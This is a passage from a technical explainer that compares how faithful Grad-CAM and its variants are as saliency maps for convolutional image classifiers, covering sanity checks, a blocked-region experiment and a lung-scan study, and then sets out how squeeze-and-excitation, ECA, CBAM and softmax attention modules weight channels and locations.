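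Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so a channel's part of the map can only copy the pattern of its feature map or reverse all its signs. The resulting errors can cancel or accumulate across hundreds of channels. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) shows that the same problem can make Grad-CAM violate the dummy axiom when gradients vary across positions. This axiom requires zero importance for a feature that never affects the output.

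### Keeping a separate gradient for each position

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds the products across channels:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(i,j)}\, f_k(i,j).$$

For the example, this gives

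$$\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which adds up to the score of 5. A ReLU for display would hide the −1, but the map would no longer present that cell as support. HiResCAM needs the same single backward pass as Grad-CAM.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to show how much each location contributed to the class score when exactly one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the class score is a bias plus the sum of each activation multiplied by its own weight. The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that weight, so when HiResCAM multiplies gradients by activations, it gets the same products that the network adds up. The table shows which networks the guarantee covers.

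| Layers after the chosen feature maps | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | HiResCAM before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact contributions | Exact contributions, identical to Grad-CAM |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Can be wrong | Exact contributions |
| Several fully connected layers, or further convolutional layers | No guarantee | No guarantee |

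The guarantee fails in the last row because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose two cells have activations $a$ and $b$, and the later layers compute the score $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When both activations are 1, the score is 1, and removing both cells reduces it to 0. But a small change to either activation has no effect, so both gradients are zero and both methods produce a blank map.

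Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, using 1,449 validation photographs with outlined objects from 20 classes. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling, since the two maps would otherwise have been the same. They then measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM's distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because the proof makes the HiResCAM map its own reference, so the zeros are not an experimental result. The experiment shows that the two maps differ in trained networks, but the distances are hard to interpret without a scale.

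Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap with the true outline (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) was 31.8 per cent in the ResNet, against 29.1 per cent for HiResCAM, and 29.4 per cent in the DenseNet, against 28.9 per cent. Draelos and Carin also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, with five workers answering each question. The workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, more focused on the named object in 18, and bigger in 16.

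A likely reason is that a channel that supports the class at one part of an object gets a positive weight at the other parts too. The map then covers more of the object than the network used. The less faithful map therefore scores higher on localisation and plausibility. This is a stronger objection to these tests than the general argument that a good map of a bad model would score poorly. Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a measure of explanation quality, but they consider Grad-CAM's larger maps useful for finding object outlines.

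The same expansion can mislead a doctor. Draelos and Carin show chest scans with two lung abnormalities for which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur.

### Other ways to weight a channel

Several other Grad-CAM variants keep one weight per channel but calculate it differently. They address other faults, and none can correct the sign of an individual cell.

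Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to find every instance of an object and to cover whole objects. They imagine three channels that detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, with a gradient of 1 wherever the channel is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patterns almost disappear from the map. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

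$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(i,j)\big), \qquad a_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k(i,j)\sum_{p,q} f_k(p,q)},$$

where $g_k(i,j)$ is the gradient of the class score. (This is a simplified form of the usual formula, and $a_k$ is set to zero where the gradient is zero.) If the activations in the example are also 1, the three weights become about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, like Grad-CAM.

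In trained networks, the correction may have little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated the coefficients $a_k$ for 10,000 images in a VGG-16. Most non-zero values were close to 1/2, because the second term in the denominator was usually small compared with 2. In the example, a constant coefficient of 1/2 would give weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportions as Grad-CAM's. Most of the difference between the methods therefore comes from Grad-CAM++ dropping negative gradients. When they compared a Grad-CAM++ map with one from Grad-CAM using only positive gradients, the two were almost identical.

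Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of the formula. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the coefficients as constants when they differentiate, although the coefficients depend on the activations, and they try to solve for many unknown coefficients with one equation per class. When the denominator is near zero, the coefficients become very large. Over the 10,000 images they ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000, and nothing in the theory justifies giving a location that much importance.

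XGrad-CAM keeps negative gradients but gives more influence to positions where the channel is active. It weights each gradient by that position's share of the channel's total activation. In the airliner example the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, so the weight is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 1.25$ and the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.75&0\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The definition in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) also divides by the number of positions, which doesn't change the ranking. The map adds up to the score of 5, consistent with conservation, one of the two axioms behind the method. But the lower-right cell still appears as support, so a map can have the right total and still divide it wrongly among the cells. XGrad-CAM also needs only one backward pass.

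Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoid gradients in *Score-CAM*, arguing that gradients can be noisy or vanish and that a channel with a high Grad-CAM weight may add little to the class score. In one of their examples, three channels had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When the network received only the region each channel highlighted, the channel with the highest weight, which responded to the animal's head, raised the class score least.

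To weight each channel, Score-CAM enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. It runs the network on this masked image and records how much higher the output for the class is than with a baseline image. It then converts these differences into positive weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues preferred to measure the output as a class probability. When they used the score before softmax instead, the map for "cat" in one photograph also highlighted a dog.

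Score-CAM requires one forward pass to obtain the feature maps and another for every channel, so a layer with 1,024 channels takes more than 1,000 passes. The masks also overlap. If a channel responds to two animals, its mask reveals both, and the resulting weight can't show which of them raised the score.

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) instead removes one channel at a time by setting all its activations to zero. It weights each channel by the relative fall in the class score, $(S_c - S_c^{(k)})/S_c$, where $S_c^{(k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. Removal measures the effect of a large change, which a gradient can miss. It requires one forward pass per channel, but only through the layers after the chosen one.

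Ablation-CAM can introduce an error where Grad-CAM has none. In the two-channel network from the explanation of CAM, the top-left location contributes 1 to the score of class A and the bottom-right location contributes 1.5. Removing channel 1 lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5 and removing channel 2 lowers it to 1, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying these by the activations of 4 and 2 gives 1.6 at the top left and 1.2 at the bottom right, which reverses the order. This happens because the drop in score already includes the size of the activations, and the map multiplies by them again.

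In the one-channel airliner example, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all produce the same picture after rescaling, because any positive weight leaves the lower-right cell at a third of the top-left cell's value. Better channel weights can improve the balance between channels, but they can't correct the error within a channel.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

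Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this with networks in which certain pixels have no path to the output, so any importance that a method assigns to those pixels is an error.

They first analyzed a small untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew the other weights and the filters at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. They proved that, if there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

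$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_c(i,j)] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert_2 .$$

The feature maps measure $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The patch of the image under the filter is $m$, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half that has no effect on the output.

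The theorem is a limited criticism of Grad-CAM. Reversing the signs of all the linear layer's random weights reverses the sign of the sum inside Grad-CAM, so before the ReLU a negative value is as likely as a positive one. The expected value becomes positive because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The theorem therefore describes random marks all over the image from an untrained network. It also doesn't apply to a network with global average pooling, because it requires a separate weight for each position and such a network uses one weight for the entire channel.

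Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment with a trained network is more informative. They removed the last max-pooling layer from VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all connections from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. The upper five rows still receive information from pixels well below them, because convolutions spread information between neighbouring positions. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of its area, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network had a top-1 accuracy of 66.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network with those connections intact.

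They then made two sets of 100 images, with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to create images of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen part.

For each map, they squared the values in the unseen part, added them up and took the square root, then divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A method that never marks the unseen part scores 0. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49, the square root of 0.24 expressed as a percentage. The table also includes Opti-CAM, which searches for the channel weights that best preserve the class score of the masked image, and Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main pattern of the feature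 maps without using the class.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods with one weight per channel marked the unseen part. The channels that detect an animal respond to both animals, and the visible animal gives them a positive weight that also applies to the other animal. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, but the differences are small compared with the reported spreads of 9 to 13 points, and both methods need hundreds of extra forward passes. Grad-CAM++ scored worse, perhaps because negative gradients no longer offset positive ones.

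These scores don't measure how often Grad-CAM makes such errors in normal use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues deliberately placed an animal of the predicted class where the network couldn't use it, and few real networks have a completely blocked region. But the experiment shows that we can't conclude a network used an object just because the network is accurate and the heat map convincingly highlights that object.

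HiResCAM's perfect score follows from the design, since every gradient behind a blocked connection is zero. However, HiResCAM can also leave regions blank that the network could use. Its enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent was unusable. The other 37 per cent could influence the output through the upper cells of the feature maps, which respond to pixels well outside the area they cover in the enlarged map. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies only to cells of the feature map, and a blank area in the heat map doesn't mean the network ignored the pixels underneath.

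### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether importance maps depend on what a network has learned. In their cascading test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. If a map stays the same after the trained weights are replaced, it can't explain what those weights do.

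Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed as the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same, even for a completely random network. The details in these maps come largely from edges in the photograph, which supports the earlier doubt about the tiger cat's stripes.

Adebayo and colleagues use a small network to explain why random weights can still produce a recognisable picture. The network has one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and sum pooling, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active units is the same at every pixel, but it changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter's weights are.

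They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM's maps changed here too and became more disconnected, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the usual summary suggests, because whether a map has changed depends partly on the measure. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, Grad-CAM's maps for the Inception v3 network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Broad, smooth maps may score as similar even when they highlight somewhat different places.

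Even a clear pass on the randomisation test would not establish that a map is faithful, because the test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that it depends on them in the right way. A program that coloured an image using a scrambled copy of the weights would pass easily. Grad-CAM passes and still marks animals that the network in the previous experiment could not use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method, and Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to reject methods for particular tasks.

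Failing a sanity check may not be decisive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In its modified tests, networks were trained on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary pixel gradients both passed. When a photograph contains a single object, the maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, so comparing them can't distinguish a method that ignores the weights from one that correctly locates the object.

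### Lung scans and differences between architectures

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps from five networks trained to classify 1,190 lung scan slices from 110 patients as normal, benign or malignant. Four were convolutional networks and the fifth was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between all of them. The networks' accuracies were similar, from 83 per cent for EfficientNet-B0 to 89 per cent for the transformer.

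The models' maps differed much more than their accuracies. In the ten test slices that Panboonyuen discusses, ResNet-50's maps highlighted broad areas of the lung instead of the tumour, and DenseNet-161's often highlighted the edges of the image. EfficientNet-B0's maps located the tumour in only one of the first three malignant slices. The transformer's maps located tumours most precisely, although in one normal slice they highlighted the background.

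Panboonyuen concludes that Grad-CAM doesn't always reflect how a network reaches its prediction, but the maps alone can't establish this. In a standard ResNet or DenseNet, Grad-CAM on the last feature maps shows the exact positive contributions of their cells. If he used the standard design and that layer, it is more likely that DenseNet-161 wrongly relied on the highlighted image edges than that Grad-CAM marked them in error. Panboonyuen suggests that this network relied on image artefacts. If so, its map would be useful because it highlights those artefacts instead of the tumour.

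The study defines three measures that might have helped to distinguish faults in the maps from faults in the networks: overlap with the tumour, the fall in the class score after masking, and agreement between networks trained from different random starting points. It reports no values for any of them, and the dataset's description mentions class labels but not the tumour outlines needed to measure overlap.

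The paper also makes conflicting statements about the transformer. The abstract says that Grad-CAM is much less faithful for transformers, but the discussion of the images describes the transformer's localisation as precise. Both could be true, since a map can highlight the tumour without showing how the network used it. There is good reason to expect lower faithfulness, because after several layers have mixed information between patches, the activations at one patch can contain information from anywhere in the scan. But ten slices without measurements are not enough to show that faithfulness was lower here.

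## How does a trained attention module weight channels and locations?

Unlike Grad-CAM, an attention module computes its weights during the forward pass, from the activations alone, before the network has produced any class scores.

### Squeeze-and-excitation: one weight per channel

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced the squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block, and won that year's ILSVRC classification contest with networks built from it. The block follows a group of convolutional layers and gives each of their $K$ output channels one weight. It first averages each feature map (the squeeze), which gives the means $F_1, \dots, F_K$. Two small fully connected layers turn these means into $K$ weights (the excitation), and the block multiplies every activation by the weight of its channel:

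$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 F)\big), \qquad y_k(i,j) = s_k\, f_k(i,j).$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $W_1$ reduces the $K$ means to $K/r$ numbers, usually with $r = 16$, and $W_2$ expands them back to $K$. Each channel's weight can therefore depend on the means of all the other channels.

Suppose an SE block follows the two feature maps from the explanation of CAM, which have means of 1 and 0.5. The block has one hidden unit, with $W_1 = (1, 2)$ and $W_2 = (0.5, -0.5)^\top$. The hidden unit outputs $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$, so the sigmoid receives 1 and −1, and the channel weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The activation of 4 in channel 1 becomes 2.92, and the activation of 2 in channel 2 becomes 0.54. With the same final layer as before, the score for class A falls from 2.5 to 1.13 and the score for class B falls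 from 1.5 to 1.33, so the prediction changes from A to B.

Each weight has its own sigmoid, so all of them can be close to 1 at once. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because they wanted the block to be able to emphasise several channels together. Later layers can compensate for the size of a weight. For example, if every channel gets a weight of 0.5, the next layer can undo the halving by doubling its own weights.

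*Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) writes the weights of a squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block as a full grid, with the same channel weights at every location. Like Grad-CAM, an SE block therefore gives each channel one weight for the whole image. If a channel responds to blue, for example, the block can't strengthen it in the sky and weaken it in the water.

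A block has $2K^2/r$ parameters, which is about 524,000 in each of the last three blocks of ResNet-50, where $K$ is 2,048. All 16 blocks add about 2.5 million parameters to the network's 25 million, and more than 60 per cent of the added parameters are in the last three. Hu and colleagues found that leaving out those three raised the top-5 error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Researchers often describe the sigmoid's output as importance. *Concurrent Spatial and Channel Squeeze & Excitation in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2018) states that it indicates the importance of each channel, and Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that "feature importance values" might help decide which channels to delete from a network. The equations do not guarantee this interpretation, and the next section examines the evidence for it.

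### ECA-Net: the same weights from far fewer parameters

*ECA-Net* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the two fully connected layers with a short filter that slides along the list of channel means. The weight of channel $k$ is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of its own mean and those of a few neighbouring channels, and all channels share the same filter. Neighbouring channels are those with adjacent index numbers, although the order of the channels has no meaning before training. The filter length grows slowly with the number of channels. The method adds only 80 parameters to ResNet-50, an average of five per block.

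"ECA-Net: Efficient Channel Attention for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" argues that the SE block breaks the direct link between a channel and its weight by squeezing $K$ channel means into $K/16$ numbers. The paper tests this by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with simpler rules for the weights.

| Rule for the channel weights | Parameters per block | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention module | 0 | 75.20 |
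| Sigmoid of the channel's own mean | 0 | 76.00 |
| SE block | $2K^2/r$ | 76.71 |
| One learned multiplier per channel, then sigmoid | $K$ | 77.07 |
| One full layer without reduction | $K^2$ | 77.42 |
| ECA with a filter of length 3 | 3 | 77.43 |

The rule in the second row has no parameters to learn, since each weight is a fixed function of how active the channel is. It still improved accuracy by 0.8 points, with the rest of the network training around it. An attention module can therefore raise accuracy without having learned which channels matter, which is relevant to anyone who reads its weights as importance.

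### CBAM: channels first, then locations

Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, extended the SE block in two ways. For the channel weights, they use the maximum of each feature map as well as its mean. The same two layers process both lists, and the module adds the results before the sigmoid:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 F^{\text{avg}}) + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 F^{\text{max}})\big).$$

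After multiplying the channels by $s$, CBAM computes a second set of weights, one per location. At each location it takes the mean and the maximum across all channels, which gives two grids. A 7 by 7 filter slides over both grids together and a sigmoid turns the result into a map $m$ of location weights:

$$m = \sigma\big(\mathrm{conv}_{7\times7}[\,y^{\text{avg}},\, y^{\text{max}}\,]\big), \qquad y'_k(i,j) = m(i,j)\, s_k\, f_k(i,j).$$

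The module multiplies each activation by a channel weight and a location weight, both between 0 and 1. A high weight for one channel or location does not require lower weights for the others. The channel part has as many parameters as an SE block because both lists of values go through the same layers. The location filter adds $7 \times 7 \times 2 = 98$ parameters per block.

The filter that produces the location weights uses only the mean and maximum activation across channels at each location. If one location has activations of 4 and 0 in two channels and another has 0 and 4, both have a mean of 2 and a maximum of 4, so the filter can't distinguish them. It responds to the amount of activity around a location, not to which patterns are active. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, adds that the filter may have a limited field of view. On a 56 by 56 feature map, each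 location weight depends directly on a window that covers less than 2 per cent of the grid.

Woo and colleagues tested each choice on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The top-1 error was 24.56 per cent without a module, 23.14 with SE blocks, 22.80 after adding the maximum and 22.66 after also adding the location weights. Weighting the locations before the channels gave 22.78, and computing both in parallel gave 22.95. These last differences are small, and the paper does not report the spread between repeated runs. With ResNeXt-50, the SE block and CBAM had almost the same error (21.91 and 21.92).

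### A weighted average over locations

Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, designed a module in which locations do compete. It treats the activations of all channels at location $i$ as one vector, $\ell_i$, and gives each location a compatibility score $c_i$ that is supposed to measure how well this local vector matches a global vector $g$ from a late layer of the network. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the module averages the local vectors with these weights:

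$$a_i = \frac{\exp(c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j)}, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i\, \ell_i .$$

The final linear layer receives only $g_a$, which replaces $g$. The weights add up to 1, so a location can gain weight only if others lose it. If all weights were equal, the module would reduce to global average pooling. For a network with one such module, the class score therefore divides among the locations just as it does in CAM, with $a_i$ in place of $1/N$:

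$$S_c = b_c + \sum_i a_i \sum_k w_k^c\, \ell_{i,k}.$$

In the earlier example, the local vectors are $(4, 0)$ at the top left and $(0, 2)$ at the bottom right. If these two locations both have a compatibility score of 2 and the two empty locations have a score of 0, the weights are 0.44 for each of the first two and 0.06 for each empty one. For class A, the top-left location contributes $0.44 \times 4 = 1.76$ and the bottom-right location contributes $0.44 \times 6 = 2.64$. For class B, they contribute 3.52 and −0.88. The module gives both locations the same weight, although the bottom-right location counts for A and against B.

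Jetley and colleagues tried two formulas for the compatibility score. One is the dot product of the local and the global vector, $c_i = \ell_i \cdot g$, which needs no parameters of its own. The other adds the two vectors and multiplies the sum by a learned vector $u$, which has one parameter per channel:

$$c_i = u \cdot (\ell_i + g) = u \cdot \ell_i + u \cdot g .$$

Either version may also need a linear layer to make the vectors the same length. The design changes the surrounding network too. In VGG, for example, Jetley and colleagues added two convolutional layers and moved two pooling layers towards the end.

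In the formula with $u$, the global vector has no effect on the attention weights, because the term $u \cdot g$ is the same at every location and cancels in the softmax. The module therefore scores each location against the same fixed pattern in every image. When Jetley and colleagues took the global vector from a different image, the attention map hardly changed. They attributed this to the global vector's values being about a hundred times smaller than the local ones. The cancellation is enough to explain the result, and it probably explains the small values too. A vector with no effect on the output gets no gradient from the loss, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, keeps shrinking the layers that produce it.

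That version still gave the best results. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced VGG's top-1 error from 30.62 to 23.19 per cent, while the dot product reduced it to 23.91. Some of the gain may come from the additional layers. In a 164-layer ResNet, the module raised the error by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

Jetley and colleagues also used their attention maps to outline objects in photographs. For cars, the overlap with the true outline was 61 per cent in a VGG with three attention modules, compared with 20 per cent for CAM in a VGG modified for global average pooling. The maps come from different networks and layers, and overlap with an object measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

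The table sets the four designs side by side.

| Design | What it weights | Do the weights compete? | Parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE block | Channels | No | $2K^2/r$ per block, about 2.5 million in ResNet-50 |
| ECA | Channels | No | 80 in ResNet-50 |
| CBAM | Channels, then locations | No | As for SE, plus 98 per block |
| Jetley and colleagues | Locations | Yes, they add up to 1 | At most one per channel for the scores, plus changes to other layers |

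### Training from the task loss alone

These modules learn from images and class labels, without labels for which channels or locations are important. (Some later modules add a separate objective for explanation, which another section covers.) The module's parameters start at random values, and training updates them together with all the other weights of the network to reduce the classification loss. For an image whose true class is $t$, the usual loss is $L = -\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is large when this probability is low.

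The gradient of this loss with respect to a channel's weight follows from the chain rule. The weight $s_k$ affects the loss only through the products $y_k(i,j) = s_k f_k(i,j)$, and the derivative of each product with respect to $s_k$ is $f_k(i,j)$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k(i,j)}\, f_k(i,j).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a channel's attention weight is the sum, over locations, of the gradient at the module's output times the activation at its input. For CBAM's location weights, the sum is over channels instead, which gives HiResCAM's formula with the loss in place of the class score.

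The resemblance to a post-hoc contribution is close. If we replace $L$ with a class score $S_c$ and multiply by $s_k$, we get

$$s_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial s_k} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial y_k(i,j)}\, y_k(i,j).$$

When global average pooling and one linear layer follow the module, the right-hand side equals channel $k$'s contribution to the score of class $c$. So training adjusts the weights using something like a contribution.

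But the loss depends on all the class scores, not just one. Its derivative with respect to $S_c$ is $p_c - \delta_{ct}$, where $\delta_{ct}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \sum_c (p_c - \delta_{ct})\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial s_k}.$$

In the SE example, the probabilities of A and B are 0.45 and 0.55. Suppose that the true class is A. Raising the weight of channel 1 by a small amount raises the score of A at a rate of 1 and the score of B at a rate of 2. For channel 2, the rates are 1.5 and −0.5. The gradients of the loss are

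$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_1} = -0.55 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 2 = 0.55, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_2} = -0.55 \times 1.5 + 0.55 \times (-0.5) = -1.10.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the weight of channel 1 and raises the weight of channel 2. In this network, channel 1 contributes more to the score of A than channel 2 does (0.73 against 0.40). Its weight still falls because it raises the score of B more than the score of A.

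Training changes $s_1$ and $s_2$ indirectly, by updating $W_1$ and $W_2$, which then produce new weights for every image. After one step with a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient) of 1 and all other layers fixed, $s_1$ for this image changes from 0.73 to 0.63 and $s_2$ from 0.27 to 0.47. The scores become 1.33 for A and 1.02 for B, so the network now classifies the image correctly. In real training, the filters and the final layer would change in the same step.

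For a module with parameters $\theta$, each step follows the sum of such gradients over a batch of training images, numbered $n$ here:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{batch}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_n \sum_k \frac{\partial L_n}{\partial s_{k,n}}\, \frac{\partial s_{k,n}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Training uses all the examples to fit a rule that turns channel means into weights. The network applies this rule to a new image without measuring what each channel contributes to that image's scores. The factor $p_t - 1$ is close to zero when the network is confident and right, so the images that it classifies wrongly or with low confidence influence the rule most. The final weights also don't record the gradients that produced them. If training converges, the sum of the gradients is close to zero, even for a channel with a weight of 0.9 and a large contribution.

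Competition changes the calculation for the module of Jetley and colleagues. Write $q_i$ for $\partial L/\partial a_i$, which is again a sum of gradient times activation, this time over the channels at location $i$. The gradient for the compatibility score is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = a_i\Big(q_i - \sum_j a_j q_j\Big).$$

Training raises a location's score only if giving that location more weight would reduce the loss by more than the weighted average for all locations. A location that helps reduce the loss can therefore still lose weight if other locations reduce it more.

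### What differs from a post-hoc map

Both approaches need class labels to train the network, but not to process a new image. Grad-CAM computes a map for one chosen class, whereas an attention module produces a single set of weights per image, which does not separate the evidence for different classes.

The weights can still differ between images of different classes. Hu and colleagues averaged the weights in an SE version of ResNet-50 over 50 images each of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. The averages were almost the same for all four classes in the early blocks and differed more in later blocks. In the second-to-last block, most weights were close to 1, so the SE module left most channels almost unchanged. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared four other classes and found that most SE weights in several blocks of the fourth stage were close to 0.5 for every class. The weights of their own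 ECA modules varied more between classes, and they conclude that ECA modules discriminate better. A weight that varies with the class shows that the module responds to the content of the image, but it doesn't show that the class score depends on that channel.

Grad-CAM needs no retraining. If a network has no attention module, however, getting attention weights requires adding one and training again. This produces a different network, whose attention weights may not describe the original.

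Grad-CAM adds computation only for predictions that someone wants to explain, whereas an attention module slows down every prediction but provides its weights without further computation. The table gives the speeds that Wang, Wu and colleagues measured on one computer and the accuracies they list.

| ResNet-50 with | Images per second | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 1,855 | 75.20 |
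| SE | 1,620 | 76.71 |
| CBAM | 1,213 | 77.34 |
| ECA | 1,805 | 77.48 |

CBAM makes the network about a third slower, although it increases the number of arithmetic operations by less than 1 per cent. This is probably because its many small pooling and multiplication steps take more time per operation than the rest of the network.

Unlike Grad-CAM, attention modules also affect accuracy, and usually raise it. But the ranking in the table is uncertain, because Wang, Wu and colleagues copied the other networks' accuracies from earlier papers, which used their own training settings. Hu and colleagues later trained ResNet-50 for longer and with an additional regularisation technique. The plain network then reached 76.70 per cent, the same as the SE network in the table, and the SE network reached 77.72 per cent, more than ECA.

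### Grad-CAM pictures of networks with attention modules

Papers on attention modules often include Grad-CAM heat maps of a network with and without the module. Woo and colleagues made these maps for ResNet-50, using ImageNet validation images and the last convolutional outputs. They report that the maps of the CBAM network cover the object better than those of the plain network and the SE network, and that the CBAM network also gives the correct class a higher probability. They conjecture that the gain in accuracy comes from accurate attention and less clutter.

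Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, added CBAM, SE or ECA to ResNet-18 and applied the networks to radar images of vehicles. They show Grad-CAM maps for four images. The plain network's maps highlight areas outside the vehicle or only parts of it, while the maps from the three networks with attention modules cover the whole vehicle and some of the background. Fein-Ashley et al. conclude that attention modules make the network more explainable.

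A Grad-CAM map made after adding an attention module describes the whole changed network, and the attention weights are only one of many influences on it. A location with a CBAM weight of 1 stays blank if no relevant channel is active there, and a location with a weight of 0.3 can be the brightest if its activations are strong enough. The map can easily be mistaken for a picture of the attention weights, especially as many papers describe the modules and the maps in the same terms. *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (2025), for instance, describes CBAM as highlighting important features.

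In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, and Woo and colleagues apply CBAM before this addition. A pattern that the module suppresses can therefore still reach the final feature maps through the unweighted input. To see the attention weights, one can save the grid $m$ from each block during the forward pass. ResNet-50 with CBAM has 16 such grids, none of which is specific to a class.

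Comparing the two networks' Grad-CAM maps still has some value, because Grad-CAM is exact for the final feature maps of a ResNet-50. If the CBAM network's map covers more of a bird, that network's evidence for "bird" comes from cells over more of the bird. If this held across enough images, it would show a real difference between the two networks.

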